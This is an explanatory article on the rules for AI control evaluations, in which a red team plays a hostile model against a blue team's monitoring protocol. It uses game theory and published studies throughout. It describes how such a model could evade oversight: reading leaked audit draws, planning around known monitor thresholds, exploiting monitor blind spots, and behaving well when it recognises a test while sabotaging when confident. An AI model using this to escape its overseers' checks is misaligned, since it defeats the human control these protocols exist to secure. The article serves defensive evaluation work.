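# Move order, rounds and stopping rules for red and blue teams in AI control evaluations

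## What a control evaluation tests and which rules must be set

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would still work if the AI model inside them were trying to cause harm. AI developers now give models long stretches of unsupervised work, such as writing code or operating a company's computers, and no one can yet prove that a model doing this work has the aims its developer intended. Researchers in AI control, the field that produced these tests, work on safeguards around the model instead. They restrict its access to sensitive systems, use other programs to monitor its actions, and require a human's approval before anything consequential happens. The full set of safeguards and procedures, called the protocol, is what the evaluation tests.

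The blue team designs and runs the protocol. The red team plays the part of a hostile model and tries to cause a harm that the organiser has named in advance, such as copying secret files out of the company. According to *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* (2025), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, the blue team succeeds if even a hostile model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. The colours come from military war games, in which American planners set blue teams against enemy red ones. Computer security adopted the practice, and AI testers borrowed it from there, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

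Either team may consist of people, programs or both. Martín Soto of UK AISI describes the usual sequence in *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*. The blue team first decides on its safeguards and writes them down. The red team then turns an AI model into an adversary, by instructing it or training it further, and the organiser runs that model against the safeguards in a test environment or a copy of the real one. Sometimes a person plays the adversary instead. A red-teamer from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks inside the AI company Anthropic with instructions to imagine himself as an evil version of its model Claude, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) credits an Anthropic staff member with starting the collaboration.

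Someone, here called the organiser, has to set the rules for both the red and blue teams. Soto would give this job to an impartial "green team" that also consults outside experts.

### Why the red team assumes the worst

CeSIA's *Control Evaluations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes control evaluations from safety tests that measure what a model can do (its capabilities) or what it tends to do (its propensities). Control evaluations measure whether the protocol works when the model is deliberately working against it, so the result does not depend on the model's real intentions.

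They stay out because they are hard to measure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. It also examined how well the models could distinguish a test from real use, which matters because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that models now make this distinction more often than a year earlier. UK AISI ran one set of propensity tests with 297 scenarios and still advised readers to treat the results cautiously, partly because the scenarios covered only some kinds of misbehaviour. UK AISI also concedes that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that commits sabotage only when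 confident of success, so a clean record does not show whether a model is harmless or waiting for a better opportunity.

Evaluators don't need to know what a model intends if they assume the worst. Let S(b, r) be the level of safety when the blue team uses protocol b and the model behaves according to plan r. For a given protocol, some plan makes S as low as possible. The real model cannot reduce safety below that level, so a protocol that is safe enough against the worst plan is safe enough against all of them.

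No red team can try every plan. It plays the worst one it has found, and a worse one may exist, so the measured safety score tends to overstate how safe the protocol is, by an amount that depends on how good the red team was. CeSIA thinks the red team usually has the advantage over a real scheming model, because it has weeks to prepare, knows all the safeguards, and can learn from failed attempts, whereas a model caught in the act would probably be shut down. That seems right for models about as cunning as their testers. The argument doesn't extend to models that can devise attacks humans would not understand, and CeSIA accepts that the method fails for them.

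An evaluation can also be too pessimistic. Soto would generally forbid a red team from training its model to have an ability that the real model lacks, because this leads the organiser to reject protocols that would have been adequate. UK AISI likewise argues that developers can save money by fitting the protocol to a model's limits, as long as they know those limits.

### Safety and usefulness

A test setting contains main tasks, which are the work the model is there to do, and side tasks, which are the security failures a malicious model might cause. Redwood Research, the group behind the original AI control paper, uses these terms in *BashArena and Control Setting Design*. In one setting described in *Introducing ControlArena*, which presents UK AISI's software library for these experiments, the main task is to update the configuration of a cloud computing system and the side task is to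 weaken the system's security.

The organiser scores the protocol on safety and usefulness. For safety, the red team plays the model, and the organiser counts how often the red team completes the side task without the protocol stopping it. For usefulness, a model that behaves honestly does the main tasks under the same protocol, and the organiser counts how many it finishes and preferably compares this with the number it finishes without any protocol.

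A blue team judged only on safety could prevent every attack by never running the model, but then no work would get done. If it were judged only on usefulness, it would remove every safeguard. Any protocol worth deploying lies between these extremes. CeSIA describes the achievable combinations as a frontier along which a developer gives up usefulness to gain safety. The trade-off varies along the frontier. In CeSIA's example, having humans review 1% of a model's actions instead of 0.1% may add very little safety and a lot of cost.

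Evaluators have to measure usefulness with an honest model because, in normal use, safeguards disrupt honest work through false alarms and delays. A model controlled by the red team might do its main task well to hide an attack, or do it badly on purpose, so its performance wouldn't show how much the protocol reduces usefulness in normal use.

### Four terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each side's result depends on what the other side does. Four of its terms are enough to begin with.

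- A strategy is a complete plan for whatever may happen, like deciding to take an umbrella if the sky is grey at eight and to leave it at home otherwise.
- A mixed strategy is a rule that chooses among actions at random with stated probabilities, like that of a ticket inspector who rolls a die each morning to pick a tram line.
- A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other side. A driver in a hurry who knows where the speed camera stands slows down there and nowhere else.
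- A zero-sum game is one in which whatever one side gains the other loses, as when two children divide a cake.

In a control evaluation, the blue team's strategy is its protocol. This strategy is mixed if, for example, the protocol randomly selects actions for human review. The red team's strategy is its plan of attack, including when to do nothing suspicious.

On the safety score alone, the game is zero-sum. The reasoning for zero-sum games still applies when a usefulness score is added, even though the red team has no stake in how much honest work gets done, provided the organiser measures usefulness as described above. Suppose the blue team wants to maximise S(b, r) + λU(b), where U is usefulness and λ is the weight the organiser gives it. The red team's plan r affects only the safety term, so the attack that lowers safety most also lowers the blue team's total most. The blue team still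 has a maximin value, the best total it can guarantee whatever the red team does. If the organiser instead measured usefulness in runs where the red team plays the model, the red team could also lower the total by spoiling work, and the two scores would no longer measure separate things.

### The rules to write down

Before play starts, the organiser has to settle at least seven matters in writing.

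- The order of moves: whether the blue team commits to a protocol before the red team plans its attack, or each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.
- Information: what each side may see, for instance the text of the protocol, the monitoring software, or the results of earlier attempts.
- Effort: how many people, hours, attempts and how much computing power each side gets, and whether the red team may use adaptive attacks, meaning ones tuned to this particular protocol.
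- The number of rounds, where a round is one turn of the blue team followed by one turn of the red team.
- Held-out strategies: which ways of attacking, if any, the organiser keeps back so that the blue team cannot prepare for them.
- The stopping rule, which is the condition that ends the rounds.
- The score: what counts as a successful attack, who judges it, how the organiser adds up the results, and what level of usefulness the protocol must keep.

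An invented example shows how much these rules can change the result. A bank wants an AI agent to maintain its payment software and asks two organisers, Marta and Piet, to test the same protocol. Each prepares 100 scenarios. In every scenario, each attempt by either red team has a 3% chance of getting past the protocol, whatever happened on earlier attempts. Marta allows one attempt per scenario. About three succeed, and she reports that the protocol stops 97% of attacks. Piet allows forty attempts per scenario and counts a scenario as broken if any of them works. The chance that all forty fail is 0.97 to the power of 40, or about 30%, so he reports that the red team broke 70% of the scenarios. Marta recommends deployment to the bank's directors, and Piet advises against it.

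Both organisers counted correctly, and which figure the bank should use depends on what it would do after catching the agent in an attack. If it would shut the agent down at once, a hostile model gets only one try, so Marta's figure is the relevant one. If staff would dismiss a blocked attempt as a glitch and keep the agent running, Piet's is more relevant. The bank should have settled this before either test began.

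### How far the rules move real results

Published figures differ as widely as Marta's and Piet's. They come mostly from ordinary red-teaming, in which testers play a hostile user or plant hostile text where a model will read it, so they bear on control evaluations only by analogy. VentureBeat took one set from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts to hijack the model with planted text succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If every attempt had carried the same independent 17.8% risk, almost no case would have survived all 200, but about a fifth did. Some cases must have been far harder to hijack than others, so an organiser who wants both the single-attempt and the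 200-attempt rate has to record both, because the second can't be calculated from the first.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both kinds of score for a single model. In several areas, including cyberattacks, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search succeeded in most scenarios. Comparing a score of one kind with a score of the other can mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had up to 392 tries per request, and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Errors by the judge, the program that scores the answers, can also distort a comparison. In a constructed example from the same paper, two systems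 that each fail half the time appear to fail 60% and 46% of the time because the judge makes different mistakes on each.

Bengio and colleagues say that red-teaming results can change significantly with who is on the red team, what instructions they receive, the number of attack rounds, and the model's access to tools. The research they cite on attack rounds covers multi-turn conversations with one model, so it shows that persistence matters but not what happens when a blue team can revise its protocol between attacks. They also warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

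*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how instructions affect attack success. Its review of 228 earlier exercises and methods found that their instructions differed in thirteen respects. Time limits, for example, ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers then kept the attacking model and its method fixed, wrote 45 versions of the instructions, and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not. Some of that gap may come from other features of the five templates behind the 45 versions, because each template had examples in either all of its versions or none. The researchers did deliberately vary the kind of harm named in the instructions, and this shifted the odds of success by a factor of about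 1.24. Switching to a different target model shifted them by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues call a success rate published without its instructions "uninterpretable". That is a strong word, but it is hard to dispute when the wording of the task matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

A red team's failure is also stronger evidence that a protocol is strong when the rules are generous to the red team than when they are tight. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate the difference for safe and unsafe models, and the same arithmetic applies to strong and weak protocols. Suppose a red team would break a weak protocol 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. It would then fail against the strong protocol 90% of the time and the weak one 10% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds that the protocol is strong by nine. If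 it would instead break the strong protocol 85% of the time, a failure raises those odds by only half. A red team with an afternoon and no knowledge of the safeguards might fail against both kinds nearly every time, in which case its failure is almost no evidence of a strong protocol. An organiser can check for this by having the same red team attack a version without the safeguards, under the same rules. CSET recommends a similar comparison for tests of a model's built-in defences, and including one in a control evaluation would take little extra work.

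## Deciding who moves first

The order of moves can change a protocol's score even when both teams play perfectly. In most control evaluations, the blue team chooses its safeguards before the red team chooses its attack. Game theorists describe this order with the Stackelberg model, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a firm that sets its output before its rival does. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees the commitment and plays a best response to it. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, adds that the commitment must be absolute, because a sensible follower will ignore one that the leader can still back out of.

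### Two tasks and one auditor

An invented example shows how much the order of moves matters. An AI agent does two tasks for a company, A and B, and a hostile agent could do damage in either. The blue team has one auditor, who can check one task a day and stops any harm in that task. The red team, playing the agent, attacks one task a day. If the attacked task is unaudited, the company loses 10 for task A or 5 for task B.

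If the red team moves first and the blue team sees which task it picked, the blue team sends the auditor to that task and the loss is 0.

If the blue team moves first and has to name a single task, it should name A. The red team then attacks B, and the loss is 5. If the blue team had named B, the loss would have been 10.

The blue team does better by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose it audits A with probability p and B otherwise, and the red team knows p but not which one will be audited today. The company then loses 10(1 − p) on average from an attack on A and 5p from an attack on B, and the red team picks the attack with the larger average loss. Raising p reduces the loss from attacks on A and increases the loss from attacks on B, so the blue team should choose p = 2/3, where the two are equal. Either attack then causes an average loss of 10/3, or about 3.3.

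That figure depends on the red team not learning the day's draw. If someone leaves the auditor's rota where the agent can read it, the red team attacks whichever task the auditor is not checking. This causes a loss of 5 on two-thirds of days and 10 on the other third. The average loss is 20/3, or about 6.7, and the blue team would have been better off auditing A every day.

| Order of moves | What the second team sees | Average loss |
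|---|---|---|
| Red picks a task, then blue responds | The task red will attack | 0 |
| Blue commits to auditing A with probability 2/3, then red responds | The probability, but not the draw | 10/3 |
| Blue commits to auditing A every day, then red responds | The task blue will audit | 5 |
| Blue draws with probability 2/3, then red responds | The draw itself | 20/3 |

The auditor, the tasks and the costs are the same in every row.

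### What the blue team can guarantee

The safety score S(b, r) is now an average, because the blue team's strategy b and the red team's strategy r may both be mixed. In the audit example, S is minus the loss. A blue team that commits first and expects the worst can guarantee itself

max over b of ( min over r of S(b, r) ).

For each blue strategy, there is a lowest safety score that any red strategy can produce against it. The blue team's maximin value is the highest of these lowest scores. In the example, it is −10/3, or −5 if the blue team may not randomise.

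If the red team commits first, the blue team can get the min over r of ( max over b of S(b, r) ). This is never worse for blue:

max over b of ( min over r of S(b, r) ) ≤ min over r of ( max over b of S(b, r) ).

The proof of this max-min inequality starts with any blue strategy b′ and any red strategy r′. The worst score b′ can get is no higher than its score against r′, which is no higher than the best score any blue strategy gets against r′. This holds for every pair, so it holds when b′ is the blue strategy with the best worst case and r′ is the red strategy against which blue's best score is lowest. In the audit example, with fixed choices only, the two sides of the inequality are −5 and 0, so seeing the other team's move first is worth 5.

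In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that this gap closes when both players have a finite number of fixed strategies and may use mixed strategies. The two sides of the inequality then equal the same number, which game theorists call the value of the game.

In the audit example, the gap closes once the red team can randomise too. If it attacks A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, the blue team loses 10/3 on average whether it audits A (5 × 2/3) or B (10 × 1/3). The red team can therefore guarantee an average loss of at least 10/3, and the blue team can guarantee that the loss is no higher, so it makes no difference who announces their probabilities first. Von Neumann showed that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a pair of strategies with matching guarantees like these.

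The theorem also covers the case where both teams choose at once, for which the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, the blue team's equilibrium strategies are exactly its maximin strategies, so it gets the value of the game on average whether it commits openly or moves in secret. Conitzer writes that committing to the best mixed strategy "does not hurt (or help) one bit". For example, a rock-paper-scissors player can safely announce that she will play each move a third of the time, but not that she will play rock.

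The red team's job is simpler when it moves second. If it knows the blue team's mixed strategy, it doesn't need to randomise, because a mixed attack scores the average of the fixed attacks in it and can't beat the best of them. The red team only has to look for the single strongest attack.

When the lists of options are short, the blue team can compute its best mixture. Suppose the organiser has measured S for ten versions of a protocol against each of thirty attacks. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, finds the ten probabilities that give the highest guaranteed score v, meaning that the mixture scores at least v on average against each of the thirty attacks. Conitzer notes that computers can solve such problems efficiently even when the table of scores is large. The guarantee covers only those thirty attacks, so this calculation can't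 replace the search for new ones.

Maximin play loses more than necessary against a weak opponent. If a red team attacked each task half the time out of habit, an auditor who always checked A would hold the company's loss to 2.5 a day, compared with 10/3 under maximin play. But once the red team noticed, it would attack B every day and the loss would rise to 5. A blue team that fits its protocol to a model's habits takes the same risk. It is better to rely on limits to what the model can do, since a hostile model can drop a habit whenever that suits it.

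### Adding a usefulness score

When usefulness is included, the blue team maximises S(b, r) + λU(b). The game is then no longer strictly zero-sum, because the blue team can gain usefulness without reducing the red team's payoff.

The minimax theorem still applies. Subtracting λU(b) from the red team's payoff makes the game zero-sum, and it doesn't change which attack is best because the term doesn't depend on the attack. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games*, call two games strategically equivalent when each player's payoffs differ only by a term that the player's own choice can't affect. Such games have the same best responses and the same Nash equilibria.

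To check this, suppose in the audit example that auditing A slows down honest work, adding 1 to the blue team's loss, while auditing B adds nothing. If the blue team audits A with probability p, its total loss is 10(1 − p) + p when the red team attacks A and 5p + p when it attacks B. These are equal at p = 2/3, as before, and the total is 4, made up of 10/3 in harm and 2/3 in slower work. If both teams move at once, the total is again 4. In that equilibrium, the red team now attacks A two-fifths of the time instead of a third, because the blue team has a new reason to avoid auditing A, but the red team's best response to any given audit probability stays the same.

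As before, this works only if the organiser measures usefulness with an honest model.

### Where the order still matters

A protocol with no randomness is a fixed choice. For example, if a monitor flags every action above a set suspicion score, a red team that knows the threshold can plan around it. Under the minimax theorem, move order doesn't matter when both teams can randomize, but that result doesn't apply to a fixed protocol. A test in which the red team moves first, or moves without knowing the protocol, will make the protocol look safer than it is.

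Randomising helps the team that moves first only if the other team can't see the result before acting. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from choosing at random which fixed strategy to commit to. In the second case, the follower sees the choice before acting, so the leader does no better than with the best fixed strategy. A blue team ends up in the second case if it draws once, while writing the protocol, and the red team reads the result there. The protocol should instead make a fresh draw in each run, from a source the agent can't read, and too late for the agent to change its plan.

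#### Games that are not zero-sum

When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, commitment can change the result even with perfect play. Conitzer shows this with a small game. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays Up, which gives her more whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If she can commit to Down, the follower does better with Right, and she gets 2. She does better still by committing to Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49. The follower then gets 0.51 on average from Right and 0.49 from Left, so he still plays Right, and she gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average. As the probability of Down falls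 towards one half, her average payoff approaches 2.5.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that this advantage is general, in that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well in equilibrium as she would if both players moved at the same time. This is because she could always commit to the strategy she would have played anyway.

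A blue team could exploit its position as leader, for instance by designing a protocol around what a hostile model would most like to achieve, but the gain depends on knowing the follower's payoffs. If the follower in Conitzer's game preferred Left, the leader who had committed to the 0.49 and 0.51 mixture would get 0.49, less than half of what she could have guaranteed by playing Up. Nobody knows a hostile model's payoffs with any confidence. As Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, a maximin strategy requires a player to know only its own payoffs. The organiser should therefore make lowering the safety score the red team's only aim.

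#### Security games

Police forces have faced the same uncertainty about real attackers. The ARMOR program randomises checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the IRIS program assigns US air marshals to flights. Both compute Stackelberg strategies, on the assumption that attackers watch the defences before they strike. But some attackers may not bother to watch, or may be unable to. In that case the defender and attacker are in effect moving at the same time, and the defender's best strategy might be different.

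*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) shows when a defender can use the same strategy whether or not the attacker observes it before acting. In the paper's model, the defender has limited resources for covering targets, and the attacker strikes one target. Covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the payoffs are otherwise almost unrestricted, so the game need not be zero-sum. If any resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover every smaller set drawn from it, then every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy for one side pairs with any for the other, so the defender can't pick an equilibrium strategy that fails to match the attacker's.

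The proof first shows that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. If some Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum, the defender could switch to a strategy that achieves it, then slightly reduce cover on the targets the attacker found most attractive under the original strategy, so that they stay the most attractive. The condition on resources makes this reduction possible. The attacker would still strike one of those targets, and each would have more cover than under the original strategy. The defender would be better off, so the original strategy can't have been the best one to commit to.

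Without the condition, the two kinds of strategy can differ. In one of the paper's examples, a single patrol can cover either of two fixed pairs of targets. The attacker is interested only in the first pair, and the defender would much rather lose one of its two targets than the other. If the patrol covers this pair heavily, an attacker who is watching chooses the target that the defender wants to protect. The best commitment therefore covers the first pair only half the time and the second pair the other half. This lures the attacker to the target the defender would rather lose and earns the defender 9.5, but it requires the defender to know the attacker's preferences. If the attacker isn't watching, the defender gains nothing by leaving the first pair uncovered, and the only equilibrium strategy covers it all the time, for a payoff of −2.

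Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. The Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games when the attacker could strike only one target, even without the condition. Failures were common when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once, and they occurred even when the condition held.

Many audit schemes meet the condition, because a reviewer who can read any ten of the agent's logs in a day can also read any nine of them. The condition fails for a monitor that staff can switch on only for a whole group of services at once. The assumption of a single attack is harder to justify in AI control, because a developer may run thousands of copies of a model and several could attack together. An organiser can avoid this problem by scoring the red team purely on the harm it causes. This makes the game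 zero-sum, and the minimax theorem holds for any finite zero-sum game, however many attacks the red team can launch.

#### Games with infinitely many strategies

A zero-sum game can lack a value if the players have infinitely many options. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a simple example in 1957. One player picks a number x between 0 and 1 and wants a high score, while the other picks y from the same range and wants a low score. The score is −1 if y is above x by less than a half, 0 if y equals x or exceeds it by exactly a half, and 1 otherwise. If the high-score player commits first to a set of probabilities for choosing x, she can guarantee an average of 1/3. If the low-score player commits first to probabilities for y, he can hold her average only to 3/7. Whoever commits second therefore gains 2/21 on average from seeing the other player's probabilities, even without seeing the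 number that player picks.

A blue team might face something similar when it can set a threshold at any value and the score jumps at that threshold. In practice, computers store thresholds to a limited number of digits, so the game is finite and has a value, but testing it on a coarser grid can still mislead. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, restricted both players to evenly spaced numbers and found values ranging from 1/3 to 1/2, depending on whether the number of steps was odd or even and how they scored near-ties. The upper end lies outside the range between 1/3 and 3/7. This is a much smaller worry than a leaked draw, but an organiser who tests ten threshold settings should try a finer grid before relying on the result.

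### Freezing the protocol before red responds

In deployment, a developer puts safeguards in place and leaves them running while the model works. A hostile model can then use whatever it has learned about those safeguards to choose when to attack. The evaluation should follow the same order. The blue team finishes its protocol, the organiser freezes it, and the red team then plans its attack. The blue team changes nothing until the organiser has recorded the score. A separate rule sets how much of the protocol the red team may read.

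The freeze should cover everything that affects what happens in a run, including the code, the exact version of any monitoring model, thresholds, audit probabilities, the instructions given to human reviewers and what staff do after an alarm. It fixes the rules but not the individual random draws. The blue team can still react during a run if it wrote the reaction down beforehand. The organiser can test a rule such as "After one caught attack, review every action for a week", but can't test a promise to respond sensibly. Real security staff would adapt after an incident, and a protocol can get credit for this if it describes how they would do it.

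Sometimes the blue team will find a mistake in its protocol after the freeze. The organiser can let the mistake stand, or cancel the red team's turn and restart it with the corrected version. If the turn restarts, the red team should get back its full allowance of time and attempts, because it used the original allowance on a protocol that is no longer being tested.

It is easiest to lose track of the move order after a successful attack. Suppose that in the audit example the blue team commits to auditing A every day. The red team attacks B and causes a loss of 5, so the blue team moves the auditor to B. When the organiser reruns the same attack, the auditor stops it and the loss is 0. But a red team with another turn would attack A and cause a loss of 10, so the change has doubled the worst-case loss from 5 to 10.

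In that rerun, the red team moved first and the blue team responded after seeing its move, as in the top row of the table of move orders. The resulting score can never be too low, because for any protocol b and any old attack r′, S(b, r′) is at least as high as the lowest score b gets across all possible attacks. Rerunning an old attack is a reasonable way to check that a repair does what the blue team intended, but measuring safety requires freezing the repaired protocol again and giving the red team a new turn.

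Research on other AI defences suggests that the resulting error can be very large. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads). The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These defences were not control protocols, and the order of moves explains only part of the difference because the new attackers also spent considerable resources. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) accepts fixed attacks as a baseline but warns that they often miss what an attacker who knows the defence would do.

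A smaller gap appears in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks. The attacker examines a tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for a language model, to infer whether particular data was used in training. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. After the defenders removed telltale tokens, an attacker who didn't adapt scored 0.548, while attackers who knew about the removal and adapted to it scored 0.653 and 0.694. The defence had some effect, but testing it only against the attacker who didn't adapt would have made the problem look almost solved.

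Using attacks written before the protocol existed causes a milder version of the same error. If the blue team has never seen them, the two teams have in effect moved at the same time. This is harmless if the blue team plays its best mixed strategy, but few protocols come with any assurance that it does. In the audit example, a red team working blind might well attack A, where the harm is greater, and a blue team that always audits A would record a loss of 0 instead of 5. The organiser should therefore publish the date the protocol was frozen and the date the red team wrote the attack behind each score. If the attack predates the freeze, readers should treat the score as an upper limit on the protocol's safety.

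## Deciding what the red team knows and how hard it tries

A frozen protocol gives the red team a fixed target, but the red team may still run out of time or ideas before it finds the best attack.

Every measured safety score is therefore an upper bound on worst-case safety. Let r̂ be the attack that the red team plays against protocol b. It is one of the possible attacks, so the lowest score across all attacks can't be higher than the score of r̂:

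min over r of S(b, r) ≤ S(b, r̂).

If the red team misses a better attack, the protocol's worst-case safety is lower than the organiser reports. More effort by the red team can narrow this gap and won't widen it, as long as the team keeps its best attack while looking for a better one.

Nobody knows how far a red team's best attack falls short of the best possible one, and the shortfall can differ between protocols. Suppose the best possible attacks would reduce safety to 70% under a simple protocol and 60% under a complicated one. The red team understands the simple protocol within a day and finds an attack that reduces safety to 72%. It spends most of its week working out how the complicated protocol works, and its best attack there reduces safety only to 85%. The organiser then recommends the complicated protocol, which is less safe but scored higher because it was harder to understand.

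The bound applies to an attack's average score, and an estimate from a few dozen runs can fall below that average by chance. This is especially likely if the red team tries many attacks and the organiser reports the lowest score, since that score is probably low partly by chance. The red team should choose its attack on practice runs, and the organiser should score it on fresh ones.

The bound also assumes that the deployed model could do whatever the red team did. A red team with tools or information that the model will never have may push the score lower than the model could. Too much access can make a protocol look weaker than it is, while too little effort makes it look stronger, and these errors may not cancel out. The organiser should give the red team at least as much access as the model could plausibly get, and as much effort as the budget allows.

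### What the red team may see

The table gives sensible defaults for a protocol that will guard an AI agent at work.

| Information | Give it to the red team? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The written protocol | Yes | The agent may read it, or infer much of it from how staff treat its work |
| The code and the monitor's exact version | Yes | An agent that maintains software may be able to open the files that hold its own safeguards |
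| The monitor's scores | Yes, on a practice copy | Practice can make up for skill that the red team lacks |
| The probabilities of random checks | Yes | The agent can estimate them from how often a check occurs |
| The random draws | No | The protocol should keep them out of the agent's reach |

The hardest decision is whether to give the red team the monitor's scores. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see a system's internal workings, those who see its outputs with numerical scores, and those who see only the outputs. They also found that a plain yes or no after each attempt was too little feedback for their automated search, because it didn't distinguish near misses from hopeless failures. A deployed model would rarely receive such scores, and probing a live monitor for them might expose it. But the model may be better than the red team at predicting how the monitor will react,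 particularly if the monitor is an older version of the same model.

An organiser can allow for this by separating practice attempts from those that count towards the result. The red team might get 500 practice attempts with full scores on a copy of the protocol, and then only one official attempt per scenario if the developer would shut the agent down after catching it once.

Leaking the random draws can undo the benefit of randomising, as it did in the two-task audit example, where the average loss doubled. The organiser should test whether the draws are secret by giving the red team the same file and network access as the agent will have, and should count it as a legitimate attack if the team finds them.

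### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers faced the same question in the nineteenth century. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which was that a cipher system must not need to be secret, so that it would cause no trouble if an enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that a system's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

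The principle allows a blue team to keep its protocol's code confidential, as long as the protocol would still work if the code leaked.

Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change. Petitcolas extends this to security systems in general, saying they should have few secrets and that those secrets should be easy to replace. In a control protocol, the random draws are the closest thing to a key, since the blue team can make new ones for every run. A blind spot in a monitor is a much worse secret because, once a model has found it, the blue team has to repair the monitor and test it again.

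The comparison with ciphers is limited because a protocol can follow Kerckhoffs's principle fully and still be weak. A good cipher has so many possible keys that an attacker who knows the system still has almost no chance of guessing the right one. But if reviewers check a random 10% of an agent's actions, an agent that knows this rate has a 90% chance of escaping review on any one action.

### A real model might know less

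A deployed model may never see the code and may have only a vague idea of how often reviewers check its work. Testing against a fully informed red team could then lead a developer to reject protocols that would have been adequate.

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) answer a similar objection. They apply security games to several problems in AI safety, including audits of the human feedback used to train models, where the attackers are people who submit corrupted feedback. They concede that attackers will not see the whole auditing strategy, but attackers can often learn parts of it, such as whose work auditors tend to recheck. Kim and colleagues therefore call the assumption that attackers observe the defender's commitment a "conservative design principle". A policy that works despite partial leaks will probably also work under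 milder conditions.

The word "probably" is unnecessary for a red team that cares only about lowering the safety score, because no plan can lower the score below the protocol's worst case, whatever the model knows.

This guarantee covers only the safety score. In games that are not zero-sum, an attacker who knows less can harm the defender more, as in the patrol example, where the defender needed the attacker to be watching.

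#### When the attacker sees only part of the protocol

*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies attackers who can observe some of a defender's choices but can't tell others apart. For example, they may see whether a guard is at a visible post, but not which of two hidden posts the guard is at when the visible one is empty. The defender can build a reputation for how often she uses the visible post but not for how she chooses between the hidden ones, so an attacker will expect her to pick whichever hidden post suits her best at the time.

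One of Conitzer's examples has these payoffs, with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Leader plays b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Leader plays d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both move at once, the leader plays a, the follower plays B, and the leader gets 2. If the follower can observe her full mixed strategy, she commits to playing a and b with equal probability. A is then as good as B for the follower, and she gets 6.5 under the usual assumption that he breaks ties in her favour.

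If the follower can't tell a from b, or c from d, the leader can no longer persuade him that she will ever play b, because a always gives her a higher payoff and he wouldn't notice the switch. Her best option is to play a and d half the time each, while the follower plays A and B equally often. She gets 3.5, more than with no commitment but much less than with full commitment.

Small changes in what the follower can see may matter a great deal. Conitzer constructs games in which the leader loses almost all the benefit of commitment if the follower can't tell just two of her strategies apart. In other games, the leader gets almost all of that benefit even if the follower can only tell which of two groups her strategy belongs to. Randomly generated games mostly resembled the second kind.

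None of this affects the value of a zero-sum game. In Conitzer's model, extra visibility never hurts the leader, who gets the Nash value with no visibility and the Stackelberg value with full visibility. These are equal in a zero-sum game, so she gets the same value at every level in between. If the blue team plays its best mixed strategy, the safety score therefore doesn't depend on which parts the model sees. Visibility does matter if the blue team hopes to deter a model with its audits, because a model can only be deterred by audits it knows about.

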